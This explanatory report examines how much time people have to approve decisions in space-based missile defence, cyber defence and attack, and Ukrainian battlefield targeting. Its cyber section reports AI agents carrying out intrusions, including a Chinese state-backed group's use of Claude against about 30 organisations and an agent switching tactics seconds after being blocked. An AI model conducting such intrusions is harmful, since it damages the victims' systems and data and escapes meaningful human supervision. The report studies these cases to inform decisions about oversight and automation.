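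Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that people can have no part in this decision. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, a panel discussion from August 2025, she points out that an interceptor gets its last update on a hypersonic target's position less than about seven seconds before its own sensor has to find the target. This is a good reason to let the interceptor steer itself, but a person could have approved its launch minutes earlier. Porter's other reasons concern the number of decisions, since many missiles would arrive together, and the possible loss of communications.

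The terminal phase of an ICBM lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys more than the warhead, so defenders who wait can tell them apart, but they then have only seconds to fire. A person can still approve the shot in advance, during midcourse, on the condition that the object survives re-entry and threatens the defended area. Glide vehicles are harder to hit in the terminal phase. Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief on the same panel, says they can turn at 20 to 30 times the force of gravity as they approach the target, so he wants to intercept them earlier.

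### A solid-fuel missile's 170 seconds

Boost-phase interception avoids most decoys because the interceptor hits the missile before the missile releases them. The missile's burning motors also make it easy to find. But an interceptor must start close enough to reach the missile within two or three minutes, and the sea off North Korea is too far from some launch sites. Many proposals therefore put the interceptors in orbit.

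The American Physical Society uses a model of North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds:

- **30 seconds after launch:** Satellites detect the missile.
- **45 seconds:** The defence has a rough estimate of its path and can fire automatically.
- **75 seconds:** The defence can fire after 30 seconds of assessment.
- **165 seconds:** This is the last moment at which a hit protects the southern part of the continental United States. Protecting northern cities requires a hit 10 seconds earlier, and protecting Alaska 20 seconds earlier.
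- **170 seconds:** The motors burn out.

Firing at 45 seconds leaves no time for a human to decide. The study calls any extra wait "decision time", but the defence also needs that time to gather evidence on whether it has detected an ICBM, another kind of rocket or a false signal, and on where any rocket is heading.

Wright shows how much the evidence improves in those 30 seconds. Between detection and the 45-second mark, the missile gains less than 10 km in height and distance. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and finished burning its first stage, which confirms whether it uses solid fuel. Waiting would therefore help even if a computer could make the decision instantly. An interceptor fired too early needs extra fuel to correct its course, or may chase a rocket that threatens nobody.

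A trained officer could watch the track develop during the same 30 seconds and approve the shot at the end, so human approval might add only a few seconds to the time the defence needs anyway. But there would be no time to find a senior official or hold a conference.

### The price of a second

Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth quickly, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a particular launch site. The defence needs enough of them in orbit that one is always within reach.

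The American Physical Society assumes that each interceptor accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km per second. Reaching that speed takes about 40 seconds, during which it covers half the distance it would at full speed. Its reach is therefore roughly:

reach in km = 4 × (flight time in seconds − 20)

If the defence fires at 45 seconds and must hit the missile by 165 seconds, the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly and can reach 400 km. Thirty seconds of deliberation cut its flight to 90 seconds and its reach to 280 km. The area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach, so that area falls by about half and the defence needs about twice as many interceptors. The study's full calculation gives a slightly larger increase, from 1,600 interceptors to 3,600.

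| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel ICBM | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel ICBMs | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel ICBM | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel ICBMs | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, rounds the last two figures in the right-hand column to 4,000 and 40,000. Frederick Lamb chaired the study.

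Taking 30 seconds to deliberate is much less of a problem against the liquid-fuel missile, which burns for nearly five minutes. The delay uses up a smaller share of the interceptor's flight time when it has 220 seconds to fly than when it has 120.

Each extra second of deliberation also adds more interceptors to the requirement than the second before it. Scaling up from 1,600 interceptors with the simple formula gives about 2,000 for ten seconds of deliberation against one solid-fuel missile and 10,000 for a minute. If an officer needed 35 seconds instead of 30, the defense would require about 500 more.

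These numbers are probably too low for a real defence. They are based on every interceptor working, one being enough for each missile, and the attacker using no countermeasures. They also leave out Alaska and the northern parts of both coasts and the Midwest. However, according to the study, better-chosen orbits could reduce the number, perhaps by as much as half.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a national defence broadly like the one President Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its design includes 7,800 armed satellites to engage ten ICBMs. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO lists how quickly interceptors can launch among the main factors that determine the number needed. The CBO puts the price of each satellite at $22 million, according to the Washington Times (2026). At that price,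 the 2,000 extra interceptors needed to gain 30 seconds against one solid-fuel missile would cost $44 billion, or about $1.5 billion per second. This is only a rough guide, since the two studies assume different interceptors. The satellites would also need replacing about every five years, because air resistance gradually pulls them down.

A designer can also keep the number of satellites fixed and make each interceptor faster. For 2,000 evenly spaced satellites facing a missile that burns for three minutes, Wright calculates that each satellite would weigh 855 kg with no decision time and 2,490 kg with 30 seconds. The weight rises because a faster interceptor needs more fuel, and more fuel to carry that fuel. Launching the extra 3,270 tonnes would take at least 52 flights of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, at 63 tonnes each.

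### What supporters say

The American plan for such a defence is Golden Dome, which Trump ordered in January 2025. Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general who heads it, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. He says in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) that outside analysts just multiply the cost of an old system. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, tells The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the budget office had to assume the number and types of interceptors.

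Both objections are reasonable, but the Pentagon has made better estimates difficult. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings.

Supporters also argue that satellites and launches have become much cheaper. John Rood, who runs the space company Momentus, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that prices had fallen by around 95 percent in 20 years. The American Physical Society accepts that lower launch costs could make space-based interceptors ten times cheaper or more, though it doubts that cheap commercial hardware would be reliable enough. Lower prices would reduce the cost of the extra interceptors needed to allow time for deliberation, but allowing 30 seconds would still more than double the number needed against a solid-fuel missile.

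According to the study, more sensors and machine learning might estimate a missile's path sooner, though nobody has yet measured the gain. If they made the evidence now available at 75 seconds available at 60, the defence could act 15 seconds earlier or give a human 15 more seconds to decide. However, software cannot observe a first stage burning out before it happens.

Rood replies more broadly that a partial defence is still worth having. He calls a perfect shield from space unattainable but favours space interceptors as one layer among several. He doubts that hitting a missile late in its boost is much better than hitting it in midcourse. Griffin, who wants the United States to be able to control space by force, goes further and calls chasing boosting ICBMs from orbit "a fool's errand". He would design space interceptors for midcourse, where they have 10 to 20 minutes. Much of the case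 for weapons in orbit therefore does not depend on the boost phase, which leaves no time for a human to decide.

Guetlein considers space-based interceptors physically effective, but he told lawmakers that boost-phase ones will not go into production if they are unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

### Golden Dome's automation setting

The Pentagon plans to build Golden Dome in two stages. By 2028, it wants to connect existing defences to protect against attacks by smaller nuclear states and against a decapitation strike, which aims to kill or cut off the leaders who could order a response. The second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Twelve companies are competing to build space-based interceptors, and they passed ground tests in the summer of 2026. Flight tests begin in 2027.

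Guetlein wants operators to choose how much of the process the system automates, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). They would increase automation as a fight became too fast for people. He added in September that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime (Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026).

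Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and work in the industry, ask who would change the setting and how that person would know that the threat had accelerated. An enemy might also learn what triggers the change. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and cite Israel's missile warnings, which can go out within seconds without human approval. But unlike a false warning, which sends people to shelters for a while, an interception cannot be undone.

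Whether boost-phase interceptors can wait for human approval also depends on how many the Pentagon buys. Suppose it buys 1,600, which is enough to stop one solid-fuel ICBM only if they fire automatically. If operators require human approval in peacetime and it takes 30 seconds, the constellation will have gaps that a surprise attack could get through. A decapitation strike is likely to be a surprise, so it may well come while the system is on its peacetime setting. To keep a human in the loop, the Pentagon would have to buy extra interceptors beforehand.

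A Booz Allen Hamilton executive told Defense One (2025) that "smart fire control" could put the human on the loop, in a supervisory role, and cut the team from a dozen people to two. That could work in midcourse, where supervisors would have minutes to stop a shot. They would have little chance to stop one if an interceptor fires at 45 seconds.

The automation setting could therefore differ by phase of flight. Even in wartime, there is time for a person to approve a midcourse shot at a single missile. Automatic midcourse fire makes more sense when hundreds of missiles arrive together.

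### Shooting down a space launch by mistake

Lamb warns that having so little time to decide increases the risk of firing by mistake. A mistaken shot at a space launch could destroy an expensive satellite or kill a crew. The larger danger is that the launching country would treat the shot as an act of war, or fear that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

A missed attack could also be catastrophic. One warhead over a large city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society. If a mistaken shot killed ten astronauts, the formula for weighing delay against a mistake would justify firing at anything with more than a 0.001 percent chance of being an attack.

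The risk of war raises that threshold. If a mistaken shot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, it causes an expected 100,000 deaths, and the threshold becomes 9 percent. That still assumes the interceptor would certainly stop a real missile. If it works half the time, and later defences stop half of what gets through, firing saves an expected 250,000 lives instead of a million, and the threshold rises to 29 percent.

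The threshold depends heavily on the chance that a mistake would start a war, which nobody can measure. But space launches and missile tests are routine, while no country has ever attacked another with a nuclear-armed ICBM. If a system observed 100 harmless foreign launches a year and misread 1 percent of them as attacks, it would shoot down about one a year.

Launch announcements and known spaceports would help a system recognise most harmless rockets, although an attacker could disguise a missile as an announced launch. A single rocket launched when tensions are low is also much less likely to be an attack than ten launched from missile fields during a crisis.

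A defence could therefore leave an ambiguous lone rocket to its midcourse interceptors. Tracking would show within minutes of burnout whether the object was entering orbit or heading for an American city, which would still leave time for a person to approve a shot. The defence would lose the chance to hit the missile before it released decoys, but would be much less likely to shoot down a satellite launch.

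## Cyber defence and cyber attack

A network defender can have as little time to act as a ship's crew, but the usual first response is to cut a suspect computer off from the network, which is much easier to undo than a missile launch. Attackers often spend months or years getting into a network and preparing an effect that they can then order in a moment.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder first needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in software that faces the internet. The intruder then uses the first computer to look for more passwords and connections and to move on to other machines. Defenders must notice this, decide whether the alarm is real, and contain the intrusion by cutting off the machines and accounts the intruder is using, but they can leave the cleanup until later.

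The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to a second. The average in its 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). By 2025 the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026).

Suppose monitoring software needs 5 minutes to raise a usable alarm and 1 minute to isolate a machine. If an intruder took the average time for 2018 to reach a second computer, an analyst would have had 112 minutes to decide whether to isolate the first one, compared with 23 minutes at the 2025 average. An intruder who took 27 seconds would reach the second computer before the alarm, so even an automated decision would come too late.

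CrowdStrike used to advise detecting an intrusion within 1 minute, investigating it within 10 and fixing it within 60. Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on attackers, told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead". But isolating the compromised machine is the only step that has to happen before the intruder moves to another, so an analyst could still spend 10 minutes investigating a typical case.

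Other measurements use different start and end points. The table adds figures from Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*, Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior*, and Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant.

| What the clock measures | Time | Who measured it |
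|---|---|---|
| Taking over an account to stealing data, in observed phone-scam cases, first half of 2026 | under 5 min | CrowdStrike, reported by Expert Insights |
| First access to stealing data, fastest cases | 72 min | Palo Alto Networks |
| Time an intruder goes undetected, median, 2025 | 14 days | Mandiant, reported by Kutscher |
| The same, espionage cases only | 122 days | Mandiant, reported by Kutscher |

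Some attacks do unfold in minutes and others over months, although each company counts its own cases and all of them sell defences against fast attackers. Criminals often hurry to steal or encrypt data before anyone stops them, while spies try to stay hidden. When defenders discover a spy after 122 days, taking another hour to decide does little further harm, and immediately isolating one machine may alert the spy to switch to another.

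Some criminals break in and then hand their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The short hand-off time is a good reason to take minor alarms seriously, but it does not mean that the second group finishes its attack in 22 seconds.

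### From disclosure to exploitation

When someone discloses a software flaw, defenders try to install a patch, a corrected version of the software, before attackers exploit the flaw. But attackers often exploit it before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. Approving patches faster cannot prevent these early attacks.

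Attackers often exploit a flaw soon after someone publishes code that demonstrates it. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that, of the flaws with published code that CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit, 91 percent were exploited within 48 hours of publication, the fastest in 35 minutes. The figure does not show how likely an attack on any given flaw is, because it leaves out flaws that CrowdStrike did not see exploited.

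A person can decide within 48 hours whether to patch, but may not have time to test the patch on every system that needs it. In October 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave three days to fix a flaw in the helpdesk software Zammad that attackers were already using, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026). An administrator can take a helpdesk offline within minutes and patch it later, but taking the software that runs a power station offline could be worse than risking an attack.

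### What AI agents have changed

AI does not explain most of the acceleration in cyber attacks up to 2025. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, now calls the 27-second breakout "human speed with better tools".

In the 2026 cases, AI agents carried out the attacks. Meyers told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent issues about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had stolen five encoded passwords. In July, an AI agent completed an attack on a decoy computer run by Amazon in 12 minutes 42 seconds.

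Maniath and Jasmin's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026), which Microsoft published in December, describes another case. The attackers broke into an internet provider and were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. They planted remote-control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft linked the operation to an AI attack tool but could not tell how the work was divided between the tool and its operator.

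### Nineteen minutes to notice, 28 hours to contain

In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports software flaws. The agents exploited the Zammad flaw and a second one to gain full control of the helpdesk server within seconds. DIVD later reported that it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, another 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain the attack.

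The detection time may not be measured from the first break-in. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, while Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September.

Most of the 28 hours went on organising people, as the volunteers had to assemble in person and write a containment plan. DIVD had divided its network into separate parts, which helped keep the attackers from going deeper, but they still stole data. A duty officer with authority to disconnect the helpdesk could have acted within minutes of the alarm. Tim Burke, a consultant whom Muncaster quotes, advises organisations to decide in advance who has that authority.

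KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* notes that Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team recommends automating containment to cut response times from hours to minutes. An organisation can also achieve much of that reduction by keeping an authorized person on call. Automation becomes necessary when the intruder needs only a few minutes, or when hundreds of machines trigger alarms at once.

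### What software can do without asking

By the earlier test of whether an action can be undone, defensive acts differ widely:

| Defensive act | Time to undo | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from one outside address | seconds | a website or supplier's connection stops working |
| Suspend an account or isolate an office computer | minutes | one person cannot work |
| Isolate a server that many people use | minutes to hours | a department stops |
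| Disconnect a whole site | hours or days | the organisation may lose its main services |
| Erase and rebuild a machine | days | data and evidence may be lost for good |

Software can usually take the first two steps by itself. The others need either a person's approval or a rule agreed with the people who depend on the system.

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and hospitals postponed surgeries.

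Rare errors also add up. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 computers, and each has a 0.01 percent chance per day of triggering a false alarm. Automatic isolation would then wrongly cut off one computer every two days on average. If 50 of the computers support urgent care, it would cut off one of those about every 200 days. The hospital could exempt those 50, have a technician call the ward before disconnecting them, and leave the other 4,950 to automatic isolation.

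Isolating a control-room computer on a power grid leaves the power on but may prevent operators from seeing what is happening. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour that the grid around them was in trouble. About 50 million people lost power. A safer automatic step is to cut the link between a utility's office network and its control network, provided the control network can run alone.

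On a military command network, security software could also wrongly isolate the link that shares aircraft positions during a battle, and a ship could then mistake friendly jets for missiles, as Gettysburg did. An enemy might even trigger false alarms to make the software cut such links. Software could still isolate a suspect machine automatically when a working backup can take over.

### Years of preparation

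Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shows how long an attack can take to build. The security company Symantec traced the program's development to 2005, and researchers discovered it in 2010. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it and tested it on replicas of Iran's equipment. Once inside the plant, the program changed the centrifuges' speed without waiting for a new order, so people had to authorize the sabotage in advance.

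Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers on 23 December 2015, striking three electricity companies within about half an hour. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer puts the preparation at about a year and a half, counting from the first deceptive emails, so another day to consider the final order would have lengthened the operation by about 0.2 percent.

The same group attacked a transmission station near Kyiv in December 2016, after preparing for about two and a half years, by Maschmeyer's count. This time it had built a tool that could operate the equipment automatically, with the date and time of the attack written into it. The power was out for only about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protective equipment, which could have led to lasting damage, but had made a mistake in that part of the tool.

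In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. If that is right, Chinese leaders could take days to decide whether to use this access, because the slow work of gaining it is already done.

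The final order to launch a cyber attack sometimes has to come at a particular moment. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Because Russia had chosen when to invade, its commanders could decide on the order beforehand.

An attacker can also lose access, for example when the target replaces a computer or patches a flaw. An attacker who learns that this will happen tonight has a deadline. A ship's crew that misses its deadline may die, but an attacker who misses one usually loses an opportunity and has to start again.

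### Why effective operations are slow

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets argues that a military cyber force needs skilled people, knowledge of exploitable flaws, tools, infrastructure, and an organisation to coordinate them. Governments can announce a cyber command quickly, but most struggle to build one that can produce effects on demand.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer instead attributes the slowness to a trade-off attackers face between speed, the intensity of the effect, and control over it. Because they work inside systems that someone else designed, they have to learn, without being noticed, how those systems behave. Rushing or aiming for greater damage makes discovery or an unintended effect more likely.

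Both arguments apply best to operations that must produce a specific effect on a specific target. A criminal who is willing to attack any poorly defended company can skip much of the preparation.

### How the United States approves cyber operations

A 2012 directive from President Obama, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences". In an emergency, the head of a department could act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without that approval.

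In 2018 President Trump replaced Presidential Policy Directive 20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified document that reportedly lets the president delegate authority for defined operations to the defense secretary. Commanders can then act within those limits without further White House debate. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation.

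Much of the time spent approving a cyber attack goes on questions that a faster computer cannot settle. Before US Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online media network in 2016, American agencies argued over whether to tell the allied governments whose countries hosted some of the servers. Intelligence agencies may also object that an attack will expose access they are using to spy.

### Whether AI shortens the decision or the wait

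AI systems have already made parts of the preparation much faster. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Brian Singer and colleagues (2025) tested language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. The models mostly failed on their own, but they at least partly succeeded on nine of the ten networks when software turned their plans into detailed commands.

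Real attackers are also starting to use AI to carry out attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November. AI itself did some of the attacking in 79 of them, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. One reported target was an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026).

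This is strong evidence against the view that intrusions must be slow. It is weaker evidence against Smeets and Maschmeyer, because most of the documented AI operations stole data and did not need to produce a precise physical effect. These operations also show signs of Maschmeyer's trade-off. The attackers in the four campaigns that CrowdStrike described in October left their own tools exposed on the internet, which let the company watch the agents work. But careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports, so the public record may make AI operations look clumsier than they are.

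An operation like Stuxnet would probably still need time to gather intelligence on the plant and test the attack on similar equipment. AI can speed up the analysis, but it cannot shorten the time a centrifuge takes to wear out in a test or the wait for an engineer to plug in an infected laptop.

Suppose planning an operation takes 18 months and approving it takes two weeks. If AI cuts the planning to one month, officials receive the request 17 months sooner but still have two weeks to consider it. They have less time to decide only if something else creates a deadline, such as access that is about to be lost or an attack already under way.

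Faster preparation could still strain the approval process in two other ways. Officials might receive ten requests a month instead of one. They might also know less about each target, because planners who spent 18 months studying a network could describe side effects that an AI agent never looked for. Officials would then have reason to spend longer on each request.

Once an operation begins, a person can approve the important steps but not every command. At 1,500 commands an hour and 10 seconds per approval, a single agent would need five people approving its commands full time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had no legal duty to supervise the AI, but people still made four to six key decisions in each campaign, including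 whether to move from scouting to breaking in and what data to take.

### Automatic counter-attack

Unlike blocking, which changes only the defender's own network, a counter-attack breaks into or disables the computers from which an attack seems to come. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could counter-attack automatically. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so the program could hit the wrong one.

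Attackers also plant false evidence. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers later showed that some of these traces were forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A system that retaliated automatically based on the first evidence could have struck North Korea for a Russian attack.

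Even when the defender knows who is responsible for an attack, the computers used in it may belong to someone else. Intruders who control a hospital's server can attack a military network from it, and a counter-attack that disables the server would harm patients. Volt Typhoon hid its traffic behind hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. The FBI obtained court orders and remotely deleted the malicious software in an operation that began in December 2023. An automatic attack on the same routers could have cut off their owners' internet access.

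Code that spreads by itself is even harder to contain. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a program that broke into computers to remove another malicious program and install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

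A mistaken counter-attack could also provoke retaliation from an uninvolved government, perhaps through an automatic system of its own. A fast counter-attack also gains the defender little, because blocking traffic and isolating machines already give protection within seconds. The case for one is strongest when blocking cannot stop the attack, such as when a flood of traffic is large enough to overwhelm the defender's connection. Internet providers can often filter such a flood closer to its source. For cases where they can't, a commander could authorize action in advance against servers that analysts have identified, with a person confirming that the attackers still control them.

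## Battlefield strikes: times measured in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies have cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from hours, or sometimes days, to a few minutes. As far as published accounts show, most of the reduction came from getting reports to the right person sooner. A person still approves nearly every strike.

### How Delta moves a target from observer to weapon

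Delta, Ukraine's battle management system, is a shared digital map that soldiers open on phones, tablets or computers. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American military's assistance group for Ukraine, explains in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute how a target passes through it:

1. A reconnaissance crew streams its drone's video to Vezha, the part of Delta that handles live footage. An operator elsewhere may have thirty such feeds on one screen.
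2. Software called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of the feeds.
3. A person looks at the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps "howitzer" or just "unknown". The person then puts it on the map with its coordinates, the time, the picture and the name of whoever reported it.
4. Everyone with permission sees the same entry at once. The reconnaissance crew keeps watching, an analyst checks the identification, and a strike crew works out whether it has the range and the explosive to attack.
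5. The commander responsible for that area decides whether to strike, using authority that higher headquarters has already delegated.

Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each item. These figures don't show how often it makes false identifications, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. David Kirichenko, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes human operators who also watch the feeds and place markers directly on the map.

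An American unit would often pass the same target along by hand. According to Andreasen, the drone crew might read the location over the radio and send a screenshot to a staff section, where soldiers type the coordinates into one program for the map and another for the artillery. He wants the US Army to license Delta, so he may overstate the contrast, but each step takes time.

A shared map can also spread a mistake quickly, because everyone acts on the same label. Delta keeps the picture and the reporter's name with each entry, but these help only if the strike crew looks at the picture or messages the person who saw the target.

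### The reported times

Most figures for Ukraine's systems come from people who run, use or sell them. *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (JL, 2025) reproduces a Business Insider interview in which Yurii Myronenko, the deputy defence minister for innovation, gave his figures. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Delta well to its allies. *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system* (Heins, 2026) reports that Germany became the first country to get access to it in November 2026.

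An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps spoke to the New York Times for its August 2026 article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* reports the results that the 8th Corps itself announced for Target Hub, a part of Delta that lists the units available to hit a target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a service through which the American satellite company Vantor and its partners send images straight to soldiers.

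GIS Arta and Kropyva are artillery software. GIS Arta assigns each target to a suitable gun within range, much as Uber assigns a passenger to a nearby driver. Three sources give times for these programs without making clear who measured them: Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) and Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…*.

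Researchers studying Russian artillery relied largely on accounts from the soldiers it fired at. Watling and Reynolds questioned Ukrainian gun crews for *Ukraine at War* (2022), a field study for the London think tank RUSI. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) uses soldiers' recollections from press reports, while Federico Borsari's study for CEPA cites Russian sources. The US military's European Command funded both later studies.

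| System and weapon | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, various weapons | 2025 | target detected | strike data passed on | up to 72 h before, about 2 min now | Myronenko in JL; oversees the military's digital systems |
| Delta, artillery | 2026 | unit reports a position | first rounds fired | at least 20 min before, 3–5 min now | Khartiia officer in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*; a user |
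| Target Hub, various weapons | undated | target seen | decision (before), attack (now) | up to 3 days before, "minutes" now | 8th Corps in Euromaidan Press; pioneered the module |
| GIS Arta, various weapons | 2022 | location received | attack begins | 20 min before, 1–2 min after | The Times in Asia Business Daily; origin unclear |
| GIS Arta, artillery | 2023 | target acquired | fire mission | as little as 30–45 s | New America; origin unclear |
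| Kropyva, artillery | undated | unclear | unplanned target engaged | 3 min before, 1 min after | Cooper; origin unclear |
| Vantor satellite images | 2026 | not stated | image reaches a soldier | hours or days before, as little as 15 min now | UNITED24 Media; the companies supply the service |
| Small piloted drone | 2025 | launch | arrival at target | as little as 3 min | Myronenko in JL |
| Long-range drones, rockets and missiles | 2025 | planning begins | ready to launch | 30 min to several hours | Myronenko in JL |
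| Russian artillery with a drone | 2022 | drone identifies target | accurate fire | 3–5 min | Ukrainian gun crews in Watling and Reynolds; possible targets |
| Russian artillery using radar, sound or radio signals | 2022 | target identified | inaccurate fire | about 30 min | the same crews |
| Russian artillery, slow cases | 2022 | target detected | fire | close to 3 h | Ukrainian soldiers in Kaushal and Cranny-Evans; had been targets |
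| Russian artillery, slow cases | 2022 | not stated | fire mission | up to 4 h | Russian sources in CEPA; interest unclear |

Myronenko's two minutes probably do not include the strike, although the headline implies that they do. In the same interview he says a small drone needs at least three minutes to reach its target after launch, which would make the total about five minutes from detection to hit. He also compares the slowest cases before Delta with a typical time now, which makes the process look more than 2,000 times faster. The Khartiia officer measures both times from the same starting point to the same endpoint, and by his figures the process is roughly four to seven times faster.

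The officer's figure excludes the time it takes to notice the target and the flight time of the shells. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presents his artillery figure as the time from detecting a target to hitting it with a drone. It also quotes the New York Times as saying that anything moving near the front can be hit "within seconds". That may be true when an attack drone is already overhead, but not when a howitzer is firing from several kilometres away.

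GIS Arta's one-minute figure is probably a best case. *Ukraine Conflict*, a trade-magazine article from June 2022, reports times under a minute for only some requests and warns that results vary. The Khartiia battalion used Delta to get from 20 minutes to three to five, which it would hardly have needed to do if GIS Arta had brought the whole army down to a minute in 2022. New America's figure of 30 to 45 seconds covers the time up to the fire mission, the order to the gun crew. Myronenko says a prepared howitzer crew then needs a few minutes to fire.

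Ukrainian gun crews may have seen a Russian drone and heard the shells land, but they could not know exactly when the drone's operator identified them, so their figure of three to five minutes from identification to impact is an estimate. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* gives similar times, three minutes when the Russian system works and 30 minutes otherwise. It calls three minutes essentially the physical limit, because a 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 km.

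### Where the time was saved

The 8th Corps says that before Target Hub, a unit had to write a target report, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision. The report must have spent most of the three days waiting for someone to deal with it, since commanders surely did not deliberate that long.

Suppose a request passes through four headquarters, and at each one it waits five minutes before an officer takes 30 seconds to approve it. The whole process takes 22 minutes, but the officers spend only two of those minutes deciding. If the request goes straight to one local commander who is watching the same map, a person still makes the decision, and the process may take less than a minute.

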